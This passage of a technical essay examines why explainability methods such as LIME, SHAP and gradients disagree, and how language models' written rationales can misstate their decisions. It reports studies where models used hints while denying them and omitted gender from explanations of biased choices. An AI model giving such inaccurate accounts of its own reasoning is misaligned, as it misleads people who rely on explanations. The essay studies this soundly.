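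Participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. The researchers picked one defendant for each pair of methods, so this figure doesn't estimate how often methods disagree in practice. It is unclear how they picked. In the text of the 2024 version they describe the examples as having high disagreement, but in the appendix they report choosing the case with the *highest* rank correlation for each pair.

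When participants saw a disagreement, they often favoured the same methods, choosing Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0%. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends", sometimes because they wanted more information or would have asked a specialist.

About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, with newer papers trusted more. Another 32% cited a match between one explanation and the participant's intuition, and 23% cited the suitability of LIME and SHAP for tabular data. People from industry cited theory more often than academics did (42% against 25%), and academics cited intuition more often (40% against 26%).

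Choosing an explanation by intuition is risky if the purpose is to find out what a model does, because it favours explanations in which the model behaves as expected. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. Someone who rejected that explanation as implausible could have missed a real bias. The result could also have been an artefact of the method, and people can't tell which by intuition.

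The study's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners either use arbitrary heuristics or don't know how to resolve such conflicts, based on 14 respondents. Of the 25 participants, 20 had used explanation methods at work, 19 of those answered the question about disagreement, and 14 had encountered it. Seven of the 14 used a personal rule, such as choosing a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five didn't know how to resolve the disagreement, and two would measure how well each explanation fits the model.

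The 86% is therefore 12 of 14 people, although the introduction to the 2024 version gives it as a share of the study's participants. Even if the 14 had been a random sample of practitioners, the 95% confidence interval would be about 60% to 96%. The result is still good evidence that some experienced users had no principled way to choose. It isn't evidence about defendants or loan applicants, who usually see one explanation and don't know that another exists.

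*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) proposes using disagreement deliberately, by giving people an explanation that contradicts the model's prediction so that they rely on the model less. That could help a loan officer who can still change the decision, but a refused applicant has no decision to make.

### Testing which explanation is right

The two respondents who wanted to measure the fit had the most principled answer, but faithfulness metrics also disagree with one another. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares them on tabular data, and starts from the complaint that there are so many metrics that users are unsure how to proceed.

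*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that metrics disagreed especially in how they ranked methods by faithfulness. Occlusion's rank, for example, varied across faithfulness metrics about as much as a random rank would. A main cause was that one metric perturbs the input much as occlusion does, and therefore favoured it. Some newer metrics, built to correct faults in older ones, were negatively correlated with them.

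The defendant at (3, 2) shows how this can happen. A metric might reduce the top-ranked feature slightly and record the change in the score. Reducing $x_1$ from 3 to 2.9 changes nothing, while reducing $x_2$ by the same amount lowers the score by 0.01, so plain gradients do better. If the metric instead sets the top-ranked feature to zero, removing $x_1$ lowers the score by 1 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 0.2, so integrated gradients do better. Someone therefore has to decide which change matters before using the metric to compare the methods.

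### Whether the methods really disagree

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that most reported disagreement is between methods that calculate different quantities, so they should be expected to disagree. On this view, disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline, a way of filling in missing features and a distribution of altered inputs. The paper recommends checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features before comparing these three choices.

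This is a fair criticism of treating every conflict as a fault in one of the methods, and the linear example supports it. But the criticism doesn't help someone who receives a list headed "main reasons" without being told what quantity it is based on. The bankruptcy explanations in the interviews would have been confusing even if both were correct.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanations to how a method fills in missing features and how it treats interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. It looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree.

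Suppose a risk score is twice the number of prior offences for defendants under 25, and 0 for everyone else. A 40-year-old has three prior offences. The plain gradient for offences is 0, because another offence would not change the score at that age. Now suppose half of the background data is under 25 and the average number of offences is 1 in both age groups. SHAP then gives offences an attribution of 1 and age an attribution of −2. Restricting the background to people aged 25 or over changes both attributions to 0, so SHAP and the gradient agree on offences.

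But age now gets no attribution, although it determines whether prior offences count. The boundary between the regions contains this information, so a recipient would need to see the boundary as well as the attributions.

### Cases with less conflict

In the 2024 version of their paper, Krishna and colleagues also tried more lenient measures, such as a weighted rank agreement that gives partial credit when a feature is in nearly the same position in both lists. These showed less disagreement, partly because of how they are defined.

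*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a similar contrast between the top of a ranking and the rest. It tests how SHAP and LIME explanations change when numerical features, such as exact ages, are replaced with broad bands. Across 120 cases, the coarsest bands shifted a median of about 5% of the total SHAP attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. The top three features never moved, so a reader who saw only those would not have noticed the change. LIME's shifts with five or more bands were no larger than the differences between two ordinary LIME runs. The paper compares ways of representing features, so its results don't show that SHAP and LIME agree with each other.

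*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) explained 27 models of wine quality that were about equally accurate. Although the models came from two families, LIME ranked the same feature first for all of them on essentially every test input. The paper concludes that the Rashomon effect in explanations does not occur in this case and that the models reflect the true importance of the features.

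That conclusion seems too strong. With SHAP, the models disagreed about the top feature in roughly 10–12% of comparisons. The paper suggests that LIME's linear formulas tend to pick out the same dominant feature, while SHAP preserves the differences between models. A lender could therefore find almost no model-induced multiplicity with LIME but some with SHAP in the same models. Neither method was entirely right about which way predictions moved when a feature changed.

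*XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations visually, treats agreement between TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and conflict as a reason to look more closely before acting on a prediction. It is sensible to look more closely at conflicts, but whether agreement indicates robustness depends on which methods agree. TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values from the structure of a tree model, while Kernel SHAP estimates them by sampling, so agreement between the two may show only that the sampling worked. LIME is a more independent check, but if all three methods miss a feature, the finding that it is unimportant would still look robust.

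## Language models that give different reasons for the same answer

LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods compute an explanation from outside the model, by querying it or taking its derivatives. A lender that uses a large language model can instead ask the model why it refused an applicant, and the model will write a fluent paragraph in reply. This paragraph, called a rationale or self-explanation, is easier to read than a list of attributions, but it is only more output from the model and may have little to do with how the model reached its decision.

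### How a language model produces a rationale

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Both the decision and the reason for it come from this procedure, and no step checks the reason against the computation behind the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, cites the argument that a model writes its explanations without access to any information about its own prediction process. (Some of the evidence below suggests that this is slightly too strong.)

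A rationale that a language model writes after its decision can't have influenced that decision. If the model writes out its reasoning (chain-of-thought) first, the decision depends on that text, but it can also depend directly on the application, including facts the reasoning never mentions.

Asking a language model for a reason can even change its decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) had models choose between risky options, with and without asking them to explain their choice. Asking for a one-sentence explanation made most models' choices more rational. Several reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, chose much the same either way, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. So a lender that adds "and explain why" to its prompt may get an explanation of a different decision from the one the model would otherwise have made.

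Experiments on rationales have produced three findings that are easy to confuse. A model can give different reasons when someone repeats the same request, it can do so when someone rewords the request or reorders the facts, and it can leave out an influence known to have changed its answer. Only the third finding shows that a rationale is misleading, because two different reasons may both be partly right.

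### Ten refusals with two different reasons

In an invented example, a loan applicant has debts of 18,000 and has been in the same job for five months. The lender asks a language model ten times for a decision followed by the main reason. All ten answers are refusals, but six give the debts as the reason and four give the short employment.

The model gave its decision before the reason, so it computed the same probabilities for the decision all ten times, apart from tiny rounding differences. The two reasons are competing descriptions of that one computation. The decision may have depended on both facts, or the model may have produced two phrases that are common in refusal letters. If the lender had asked for reasoning before the decision, the samples could have reached the refusal in different ways, and each reason could have been right for its own sample.

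The lender could make the model always choose the most probable token, which would remove most of the variation. The model would then cite the applicant's debts every time, but the debts would be no more likely to be the real reason.

The six-to-four split also does not show which reason is more important. With only ten samples, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of rationales that cite the debts runs from about 26% to 88%.

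A better test is to change one fact at a time and ask for the decision again. The lender first reduces the debts to 2,000 and leaves everything else alone, then restores the debts and changes the employment to six years. The table shows how many of ten samples would refuse the loan under three rules that the model might be following:

| Application | Only short employment matters | Either problem is enough | Both problems are needed |
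|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Debts reduced | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Employment lengthened | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Both changed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test works well under the first rule. Reducing the debts has no effect, so the six rationales that gave the debts as the reason were wrong, even though they were the majority.

Under the second rule, neither change alone affects the decision, so someone who tried only single changes would conclude that neither reason mattered. Under the third, each change alone reverses the decision, so both reasons pass the test, but the test doesn't show how to divide responsibility between them. Changing both facts together distinguishes the second rule from a model that ignores both facts, but an application with 20 facts has 190 pairs to test and many more combinations of three or more.

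The edited applications can also be implausible. If an edit gives a 19-year-old applicant six years in the same job, the applicant would have started at 13, and the model might refuse the loan because the application looks false. The test also shows only how the decision depends on the facts in the application, not what happens inside the model or whether the rationale came from the same computation as the decision.

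### Repeating and rewording the request

Researchers have measured splits between reasons like the invented one. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) reports a test in which a model ranked the three most important features behind a decision, then did so again for the same input. When the model could describe the features in its own words, 93% of the ranked positions changed in a task about recommending advisors and 86% in a task about monitoring prompts. When it had a fixed list of feature names, about 24% changed in both tasks.

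Much of the apparent disagreement was therefore probably due to wording, since "high debts" and "debt burden" count as different reasons in free text. The remaining 24% is harder to interpret because swapping the first and second features counts as two changed positions, even though the applicant would still see the same three reasons.

Decisions can be far more stable than the reasons given for them. *The Stability Trap* (2026) used language models to judge whether instructions had been followed, and repeated each judgement. The verdicts were over 99% stable, but the evidence cited for them often changed, especially when a model could either quote a passage or simply assert its conclusion. Some of this variation is harmless, because two different quotations can prove the same violation. But changing reasons are a problem for a refused applicant if each one suggests a different remedy.

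A model's later answers may also be inconsistent with the reasons it gave earlier. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) tested this by asking models why a text was or wasn't toxic, then prompting them again about their reasons. Only the largest model, Llama-70B, gave answers consistent with its stated reasons.

The most detailed early evidence on rewording comes from Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* They asked a model to make a small edit to a text that would reverse its own answer, then submitted the edited text in a new session. They used a new session because the earlier request alone might otherwise lead the model to give the opposite answer. In their example, Llama 2 rejects a biology graduate for a senior software job, changes the degree to computer science, and accepts the edited CV in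 the new session, so its explanation passes the test.

They also asked models to list or black out the words they needed to answer. Success depended heavily on the task. For the largest Llama 2 model, the edits worked consistently only on film reviews, and the lists of important words worked only on two other tasks, a simple puzzle about where people are and a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

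Rewording the requests made little difference to how often Llama 2's explanations passed, but two wordings with the same pass rate could still produce different reasons for the same text. Madsen and colleagues also did not vary the order of facts in the input. A lender could test the effect of order by listing the applicant's employment before the debts and checking whether the six-to-four split reverses.

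### Influences that the rationale leaves out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning would mention a bias they had added to the prompt, such as a suggestion that the answer is A. If the suggestion changed the model's answer and the reasoning never mentioned it, they counted the reasoning as unfaithful. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) describe this method in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*.

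Chen and colleagues applied hidden-cue tests to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which reasoning models used a hint in the question while denying that they saw one. Reasoning models seem to be better than older models at reporting such influences. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the comparison covered only one kind of hint, a suggestion from the user, on one set of questions.

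An experimenter can also find omissions without planting a hint. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different skills and personalities. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age, skills and personality, but never gender.

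The stated reasons mattered little. Across the two versions, the woman won an average of 72% of the time, while the candidate with the second set of skills and the younger age won only 52%. Every rationale left out gender, so a lender that checked only for variation between samples would miss this kind of error.

Matton and colleagues developed the comparison into a general score. For each fact in a question, a second language model writes versions with that fact changed or removed. The *causal effect* of the fact is the average difference between the model's answer probabilities before and after the change:

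$$\text{CE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x'} \sum_{y} P(y \mid x') \ln \frac{P(y \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the original question, $x'$ runs over its $n$ changed versions, and $y$ runs over the possible answers. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of rationales that present the fact as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two effects across all the facts in the question.

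Suppose the loan model rejects the original application 95% of the time, the version with lower debts 90% of the time, and the version with longer employment 20% of the time. The causal effects are about 0.02 for debts and 1.91 for employment. If 60% of rationales cite debts and 40% cite employment, the correlation between a factor's effect and how often it is cited is −1, the worst possible score. Including the applicant's home town, which has no effect and never appears in a rationale, raises the correlation to 0.20, although the rationales are the same. A decent score can therefore come partly from irrelevant facts that the model leaves out.

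Matton and colleagues used 30 questions designed to expose social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses to each version. These are the scores, with 90% credible intervals in brackets:

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

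GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored highest on both sets, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the models confidently. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined. GPT-4o's explanations always referred to what the men were doing, which had a causal effect of only 0.03, and never to their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The researchers suspect that safety training made the models decline to answer when a question mentioned social identity, a reason the explanations never gave.

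In a medical question about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07 on its answer, and never her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32. Such omissions are a concern if a doctor uses the explanation to decide whether to trust the answer. But the second language model sometimes made mistakes when editing the questions, and the method doesn't work well with correlated facts.

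### Why the tests give different verdicts

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another. A model could produce consistent answers and explanations through two unrelated internal processes.

Parcalabescu and Frank compared eight existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the smallest base version of Llama 2 passed 65% of the time on a test that inserts words into the input and 1% of the time on a test that plants a suggested answer.

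Results for GPT-2, an old and weak model, show why the verdicts can differ so much. On the same task, it passed the planted-suggestion test 100% of the time and a test that cuts its reasoning short 0% of the time. Neither the suggestion nor the cut changed its answer, which counts as a pass on the first test and a failure on the second. A model whose answer rarely changes with its prompt can therefore look perfectly faithful or completely unfaithful, depending on whether the test requires the answer to stay the same or to change.

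The test that shortens the reasoning may also mislead on easy questions. If the model could answer without writing anything, its answer may stay the same after the reasoning is shortened, even if that reasoning accurately described how the model reached it.

Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative applies SHAP to the words of the prompt, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and measures how similar the two sets of attributions are. This tests whether the same words influenced both, but not whether the explanation's claims about those words are true. The researchers call it another measure of self-consistency.

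Self-consistency is still useful to an applicant. If the stated reason for a rejection is the applicant's debts, but reducing them never changes the decision, the applicant has received bad advice, regardless of how the model reached it.

### Rationales that help predict decisions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, doubt that planted hints will remain a useful test, because they rarely change newer models' answers. They also criticise tests that change one fact at a time, since these miss combinations like the ones in the loan table. Their own test measures whether a rationale helps an observer predict the model's decisions in similar cases.

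Researchers turned rows from seven public datasets into short descriptions of people or situations and asked 18 models for a yes-or-no decision with an explanation. The topics included heart disease, income, employees likely to resign, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers paired each case with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which mostly avoided impossible combinations. Five other language models then predicted the decision in the second case, with and without seeing the explanation for the first.

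The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanation has added 9 of the 30 points available, so the result is 30%. Across the 18 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, this percentage ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Raw accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points.

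Any sensible explanation might produce these gains, so the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one that a model from a different family wrote for the same answer. The result fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 family. Every family's own explanations did better by a small but statistically significant margin, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

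But about 90% of the benefit remained when an outsider wrote the explanation. So most of what a rationale conveys may be what any well-informed reader would guess from the case and the decision. Such a rationale can be useful for prediction even if it doesn't describe how the model produced the decision.

Between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. In one example, a self-driving car could continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

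Randomness in the decisions explains only part of the shortfall. Even a perfect predictor would sometimes be wrong about a model that gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that this randomness limits the result to 77.8%, far above the 35.6% they measured. However, each model gave only one explanation per case, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation that cites the debts would predict as well as one that cites employment.

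The benefit may not extend far beyond simple decisions about structured cases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tried a similar test on unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because the trained models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong.

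Consistent with these mixed results, *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale can communicate a possible reason or suggest a hypothesis, but its plausibility is not evidence that it identifies the source of the decision. A lender could reasonably use a rationale to choose which facts to change first in a test. Sending it to the applicant untested would be much riskier, because an average gain in prediction is little evidence that a particular explanation is right.

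### A Rashomon set of written explanations

A paper from July 2026 treats the existence of many explanations as an advantage. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, defines a "Rashomon Explanation" as a set of explanations that are close to the truth and lead to accurate predictions:

$$\{E : d(E, E_S) \le \theta \ \text{ and } \ f_E \in \mathcal{R}(\theta)\}.$$

Here $E_S$ is the true explanation, $d$ measures the distance from it, $f_E$ is a prediction model that takes $E$ as part of its input, and $\mathcal{R}(\theta)$ is the ordinary Rashomon set with tolerance $\theta$.

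An explanation is "useful" in this sense if it supports accurate prediction of outcomes in the population, such as which customers will leave a bank. Li makes no claim about causes or about whether people would find the explanation helpful. "Faithful" also has an unusual meaning here: close to the true relationship between features and outcomes in the data. An explanation could meet both conditions and still be wrong about why a particular deployed model refused an applicant.

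Li's system uses one prompt to write rules from labelled examples, a second to predict outcomes from those rules, and a third to revise the rules after mistakes. The process runs many times with reworded prompts and a random 20% of the features hidden. A final step combines the explanations from these runs and keeps only claims that appear in more than half of them. Li reports that the system predicts better than existing methods on data about bank customers, transplant patients and clicks on live-streamed videos.

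The prediction is tied more closely to the rationale here than in an ordinary chat, because the second prompt tells the model to rely strictly on the written rules. A lender could check whether the model follows this instruction by changing the rules and seeing whether the predictions change accordingly.

In a small experiment, a partly wrong explanation still helped GPT-4o considerably in predicting artificial credit scores. The model's typical error was 5.97 without an explanation, 3.36 with one whose feature weights contained 10% noise, and 0.81 with the true explanation.

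The same artificial data only mildly support the claim that no single explanation can be trusted. Li trained five kinds of model on them and found that SHAP ranked the features differently from model to model, but credit inquiries always came first and length of credit history second. Only the last two features changed places, and their true importances were almost equal, at 24 and 25.

Li proves that explanations closer to the truth allow better predictions, provided that closeness also limits how far the data implied by the explanation can differ from the real data. The proof that the set isn't empty needs something like the reverse, that an explanation far from the truth can't lead to near-optimal predictions. This assumption fails for the lender with two identical debt records, unless $d$ treats explanations based on either record as the same. If the truth depends only on the stated debt,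 an explanation based only on the credit bureau's figure predicts equally well.

The majority rule can also discard the right reason. Applied directly to the ten refusals, it would keep the debts and drop the short employment, even if the model's decision depended only on employment. Li's system would first try to correct explanations that predict badly, but it checks them against real outcomes. If debts do predict default, an explanation citing them could pass that check even if they had no effect on the model's decision.

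## Frameworks that derive the rival methods from one formula

An attribution is the result of a known calculation, whereas a language model's rationale comes with no definition of what it measures. Researchers have derived LIME, SHAP, occlusion and the gradient methods from common procedures with only a few settings, although their calculations look unrelated. Two methods with different settings can measure different things about the same refusal, and both results can be correct.

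### Removing features

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, unify 26 existing methods that measure a feature's influence by removing it from the model. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so each method needs a way to fill the gap. A method is defined by how it does this, which model output it measures, and how it condenses the results into one number per feature.

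| Method | How it removes a feature | Output it watches | How it summarises the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | sets it to zero | the prediction | removes one feature at a time from the full record |
| LIME for tables | draws a random replacement value | the prediction | fits a linear formula to many altered records |
| Kernel SHAP | takes the value from background rows | the prediction | averages the feature's effect over all orders |

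The output could also be the model's loss, as in a variant called LossSHAP. Suppose the lender refuses someone who would have repaid. A feature that raised the applicant's risk score then has a positive attribution under SHAP but a negative one under LossSHAP, because the feature made the prediction less accurate.

Changing only the summary can change the main reason. Suppose a risk score adds 4 points if the applicant has high debts, short employment or both, and 1 point for a recent application to another lender. An applicant with all three problems scores 5. Removing a problem means replacing it with a harmless value.

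| Summary | High debts | Short employment | Recent application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one problem from the full record | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Add one problem to a harmless record | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With occlusion's summary, the recent application is the only reason for the high score. With either of the others, it is the least important.

Covert and colleagues prove that LIME's fitting procedure can produce every row of this table, if one drops its usual penalty on the coefficients and changes how much weight each altered record gets. Weighting only the full record and the records with one feature missing gives the first row. Weighting only the empty record and the records with one feature present gives the second. The Shapley values come from giving each subset $S$ of the $d$ features the weight

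$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

This weight is infinite for the empty and full records, so the fitted formula must match the model exactly on both, which gives the sum property.

Equal weights give the Banzhaf value, an older measure of power in voting games, which here is also (2, 2, 1). But the fitted formula is then wrong by 1 point on all eight combinations of the three problems, because a sum of separate contributions cannot represent the rule "either problem is enough". A lender could report this error as a warning that a list of contributions describes the decision badly.

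To see which choices matter in practice, Covert and colleagues combined six ways of removing features with five summaries and applied all 30 methods to a model that predicts income from 12 features. Across 256 people, replacing the removed features with values from whole background rows gave nearly the same attributions as drawing each missing value separately. Using default values or uniformly random values gave very different attributions. Among the summaries, the average prediction when a feature is present differed most from the rest. In the loan example it would give (4.5, 4.5, 4), because each feature also gets credit for points that come from the others.

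The choice of how to remove features also affects tests of faithfulness. Covert and colleagues explained a digit classifier's loss on 100 images, then removed the top-ranked pixels and measured how much the loss rose, with a higher score counting as better. They compared Shapley explanations that replaced pixels with zeros and explanations that used a second model trained to handle missing pixels. In each test, the explanations that removed pixels the same way as the test scored higher. When the test used zeros, the zero-based explanations scored 10.3 and the model-based ones 4.4. When the test used the second model, the zero-based explanations scored 0.5 and the model-based ones 3.2.

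### Fitting a simple model nearby

Gradient methods don't remove features, so they fall outside this framework. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, cover them with a different idea, that an explanation is a simple model $g$ fitted to the complex model $f$ on records near the applicant's. The formula is

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

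Here $x_0$ is the applicant's record, and $\xi$ is a random change that the method either adds to the record or multiplies it by. The distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ of these changes is the neighbourhood. The class $\mathcal{G}$ contains the simple models, in practice linear formulas, and the weights of the best one are the attributions. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$, using the squared difference between either their outputs or their slopes (gradient matching).

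| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | add normally distributed noise | gradient matching |
| Plain gradients | the same, as the noise shrinks to zero | gradient matching |
| C-LIME, a LIME variant | add normally distributed noise | squared error |
| Integrated gradients | multiply the whole record by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | the same, as the range shrinks towards 1 | gradient matching |
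| LIME | switch features on or off, favouring records close to the original | squared error |
| Kernel SHAP | switch features on or off, with Shapley weights | squared error |
| Occlusion | switch off one feature at a time | squared error on the change in score |

For the gradient methods, the minimisation takes one step. With added noise, the average loss is $\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x_0+\xi) - w\|^2$. The $w$ that minimises an average squared distance is the mean, so

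$$w = \mathbb{E}\,[\nabla f(x_0 + \xi)],$$

which is SmoothGrad. With multiplication, the method measures slopes with respect to each feature's multiplier, and the chain rule brings in a factor of $x_0$:

$$w = x_0 \odot \mathbb{E}\,[\nabla f(\xi x_0)],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. This is integrated gradients from a baseline of zero.

Han and colleagues checked the derivations by minimising the formula numerically for 100 records and comparing the resulting explanations with those from standard software. The two sets were very similar.

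Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't fit the formula, because it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, so no approximation of the function can reproduce it. Han and colleagues also exclude Grad-CAM, because they say its maps don't depend on the model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the weight test of Adebayo and colleagues, in which Grad-CAM's maps changed substantially.

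### Why the methods formed groups on COMPAS

The two groups of gradient methods that Krishna and colleagues found on the recidivism data correspond to two types of neighbourhood in the formula. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad add noise to the record, while gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply the record by noise, which brings in the extra factor of $x_0$. The methods in each pair differ only in the width of the neighbourhood.

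On a linear model with coefficients $w$, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion also give $w \odot x_0$ if switching a feature off means setting it to zero. They should therefore resemble integrated gradients more than plain gradients, and they did in Han and colleagues' experiments on national life-expectancy data and home-equity credit applications. But C-LIME belongs with SmoothGrad because it adds noise, so knowing that someone "used LIME" is not enough to tell which group the explanation belongs to.

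### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues then prove that no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the simple models can match the complex one. They require a valid loss, meaning one whose average is zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ agree on every altered record. (For gradient matching, they may differ by a constant.) They define the distance from the complex model to the simple class as

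$$d(f,\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \ell(f,g,0,x),$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs. This is the worst-case loss of the simple model whose worst case is smallest. Now take any explanation $g^*$ whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ everywhere in its own neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}_1$. There is always another neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}_2$ of the same record in which

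$$\max_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}_2} \ell(f, g^*, x_0, \xi) \ge d(f,\mathcal{G}).$$

The proof starts with the input where $g^*$ has its largest loss. That loss is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$, because every simple model's worst-case loss is at least that large. The proof then defines $\mathcal{Z}_2$ as the straight line from $x_0$ to that input.

For example, the score of the defendant with three prior offences was $\min(x_1, 1) + 0.1\,x_2$, with $x_1 = 3$ offences and $x_2 = 2$ years. The plain gradient corresponds to the linear formula $1 + 0.1\,x_2$, which is exact for one or more offences but wrong by 1 at zero offences. Every linear formula is off by at least 1/3 somewhere in the range from zero to three offences, so $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ is 1/3 if the loss is the absolute error.

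Kernel SHAP with a baseline of zero gives 1 to the offences and 0.2 to the years. These numbers exactly reproduce the model's scores on the four records the method considers: 0 with both features off, 1 with only the offences, 0.2 with only the years, and 1.2 with both. But someone who spread the 1 point evenly over three offences would wrongly expect the score to fall by a third of a point if a court struck one out. Plain gradients and Kernel SHAP are each faithful to the model in their own neighbourhood but misleading in the other's.

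The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The bad neighbourhood may extend to a record that no real person could have, and the proof doesn't show that a different explanation would do better there, though one does in the defendant's case. The theorem also guarantees nothing if the model is itself linear, because $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ is then zero.

Han and colleagues also found the pattern in trained networks. They took the features that each method ranked lowest, set them to zero or added noise to them, and measured how much the prediction changed. Methods that multiply by the record's values or switch features off did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when noise was added.

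### A rule for choosing a method

Han and colleagues propose choosing a method by *model recovery*. If the complex model belongs to the simple class, the method should return that model exactly for some setting of the noise. On the earlier score $2x_1 + 3x_2$, plain gradients pass because they return the model's coefficients, (2, 3), while integrated gradients fail because they return (8, 6).

For continuous features, they therefore recommend plain gradients, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or versions of integrated gradients and gradient times input that omit the final multiplication. For yes-or-no features, they recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion. They recommend none of the eight methods for features with more than two discrete values, such as a number of loans. For example, a model might treat zero loans and four loans alike but penalise two. For an applicant with four, a method that only compared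 the prediction with the one for zero loans would find no change and miss the penalty.

I don't think this rule helps a lender much. Credit files usually mix all three kinds of feature, so no single method on the list suits the whole file. The rule also tests methods only on models simple enough to need no separate explanation. The plain gradient passes the test but still gives the defendant's offences an attribution of zero. A method that returns (8, 6) instead of (2, 3) loses little information, since anyone who knows the applicant's values can divide by them, unless a value is zero.

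Another problem with multiplying by the input is that the result depends on where each feature's scale starts. Han and colleagues rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so switching a feature off by setting it to zero gave it the lowest value in the data. For income, that would compare the applicant with the poorest person in the data. Han and colleagues' formula fixes this substitute value at zero, while Covert and colleagues treat it as a choice.

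### Which neighbourhood a refused applicant needs

Newer frameworks cover more methods but leave this choice open. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) recovers existing attributions by choosing different measures, which determine how much weight each possible input gets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* extends the list of choices to five and matches each to a question:

- What does it mean for a feature to be absent?
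- What is the comparison?
- Along what path does the method move from the comparison to the applicant?
- Which nearby records count as local?
- What quantity does the method pass back through the network's layers?

The last question brings in layer-wise relevance propagation, which Han and colleagues had to leave out.

The survey concludes that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers. That seems right when the explanation has no stated purpose, but an applicant usually has a more specific question, to which some answers are wrong. An applicant who wants to know what repaying one loan would do needs the model's score with one loan fewer, which neither the slope at a point nor a comparison with zero loans is guaranteed to give. If the question is why other people were accepted, the explanation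 needs to use accepted people as the background.

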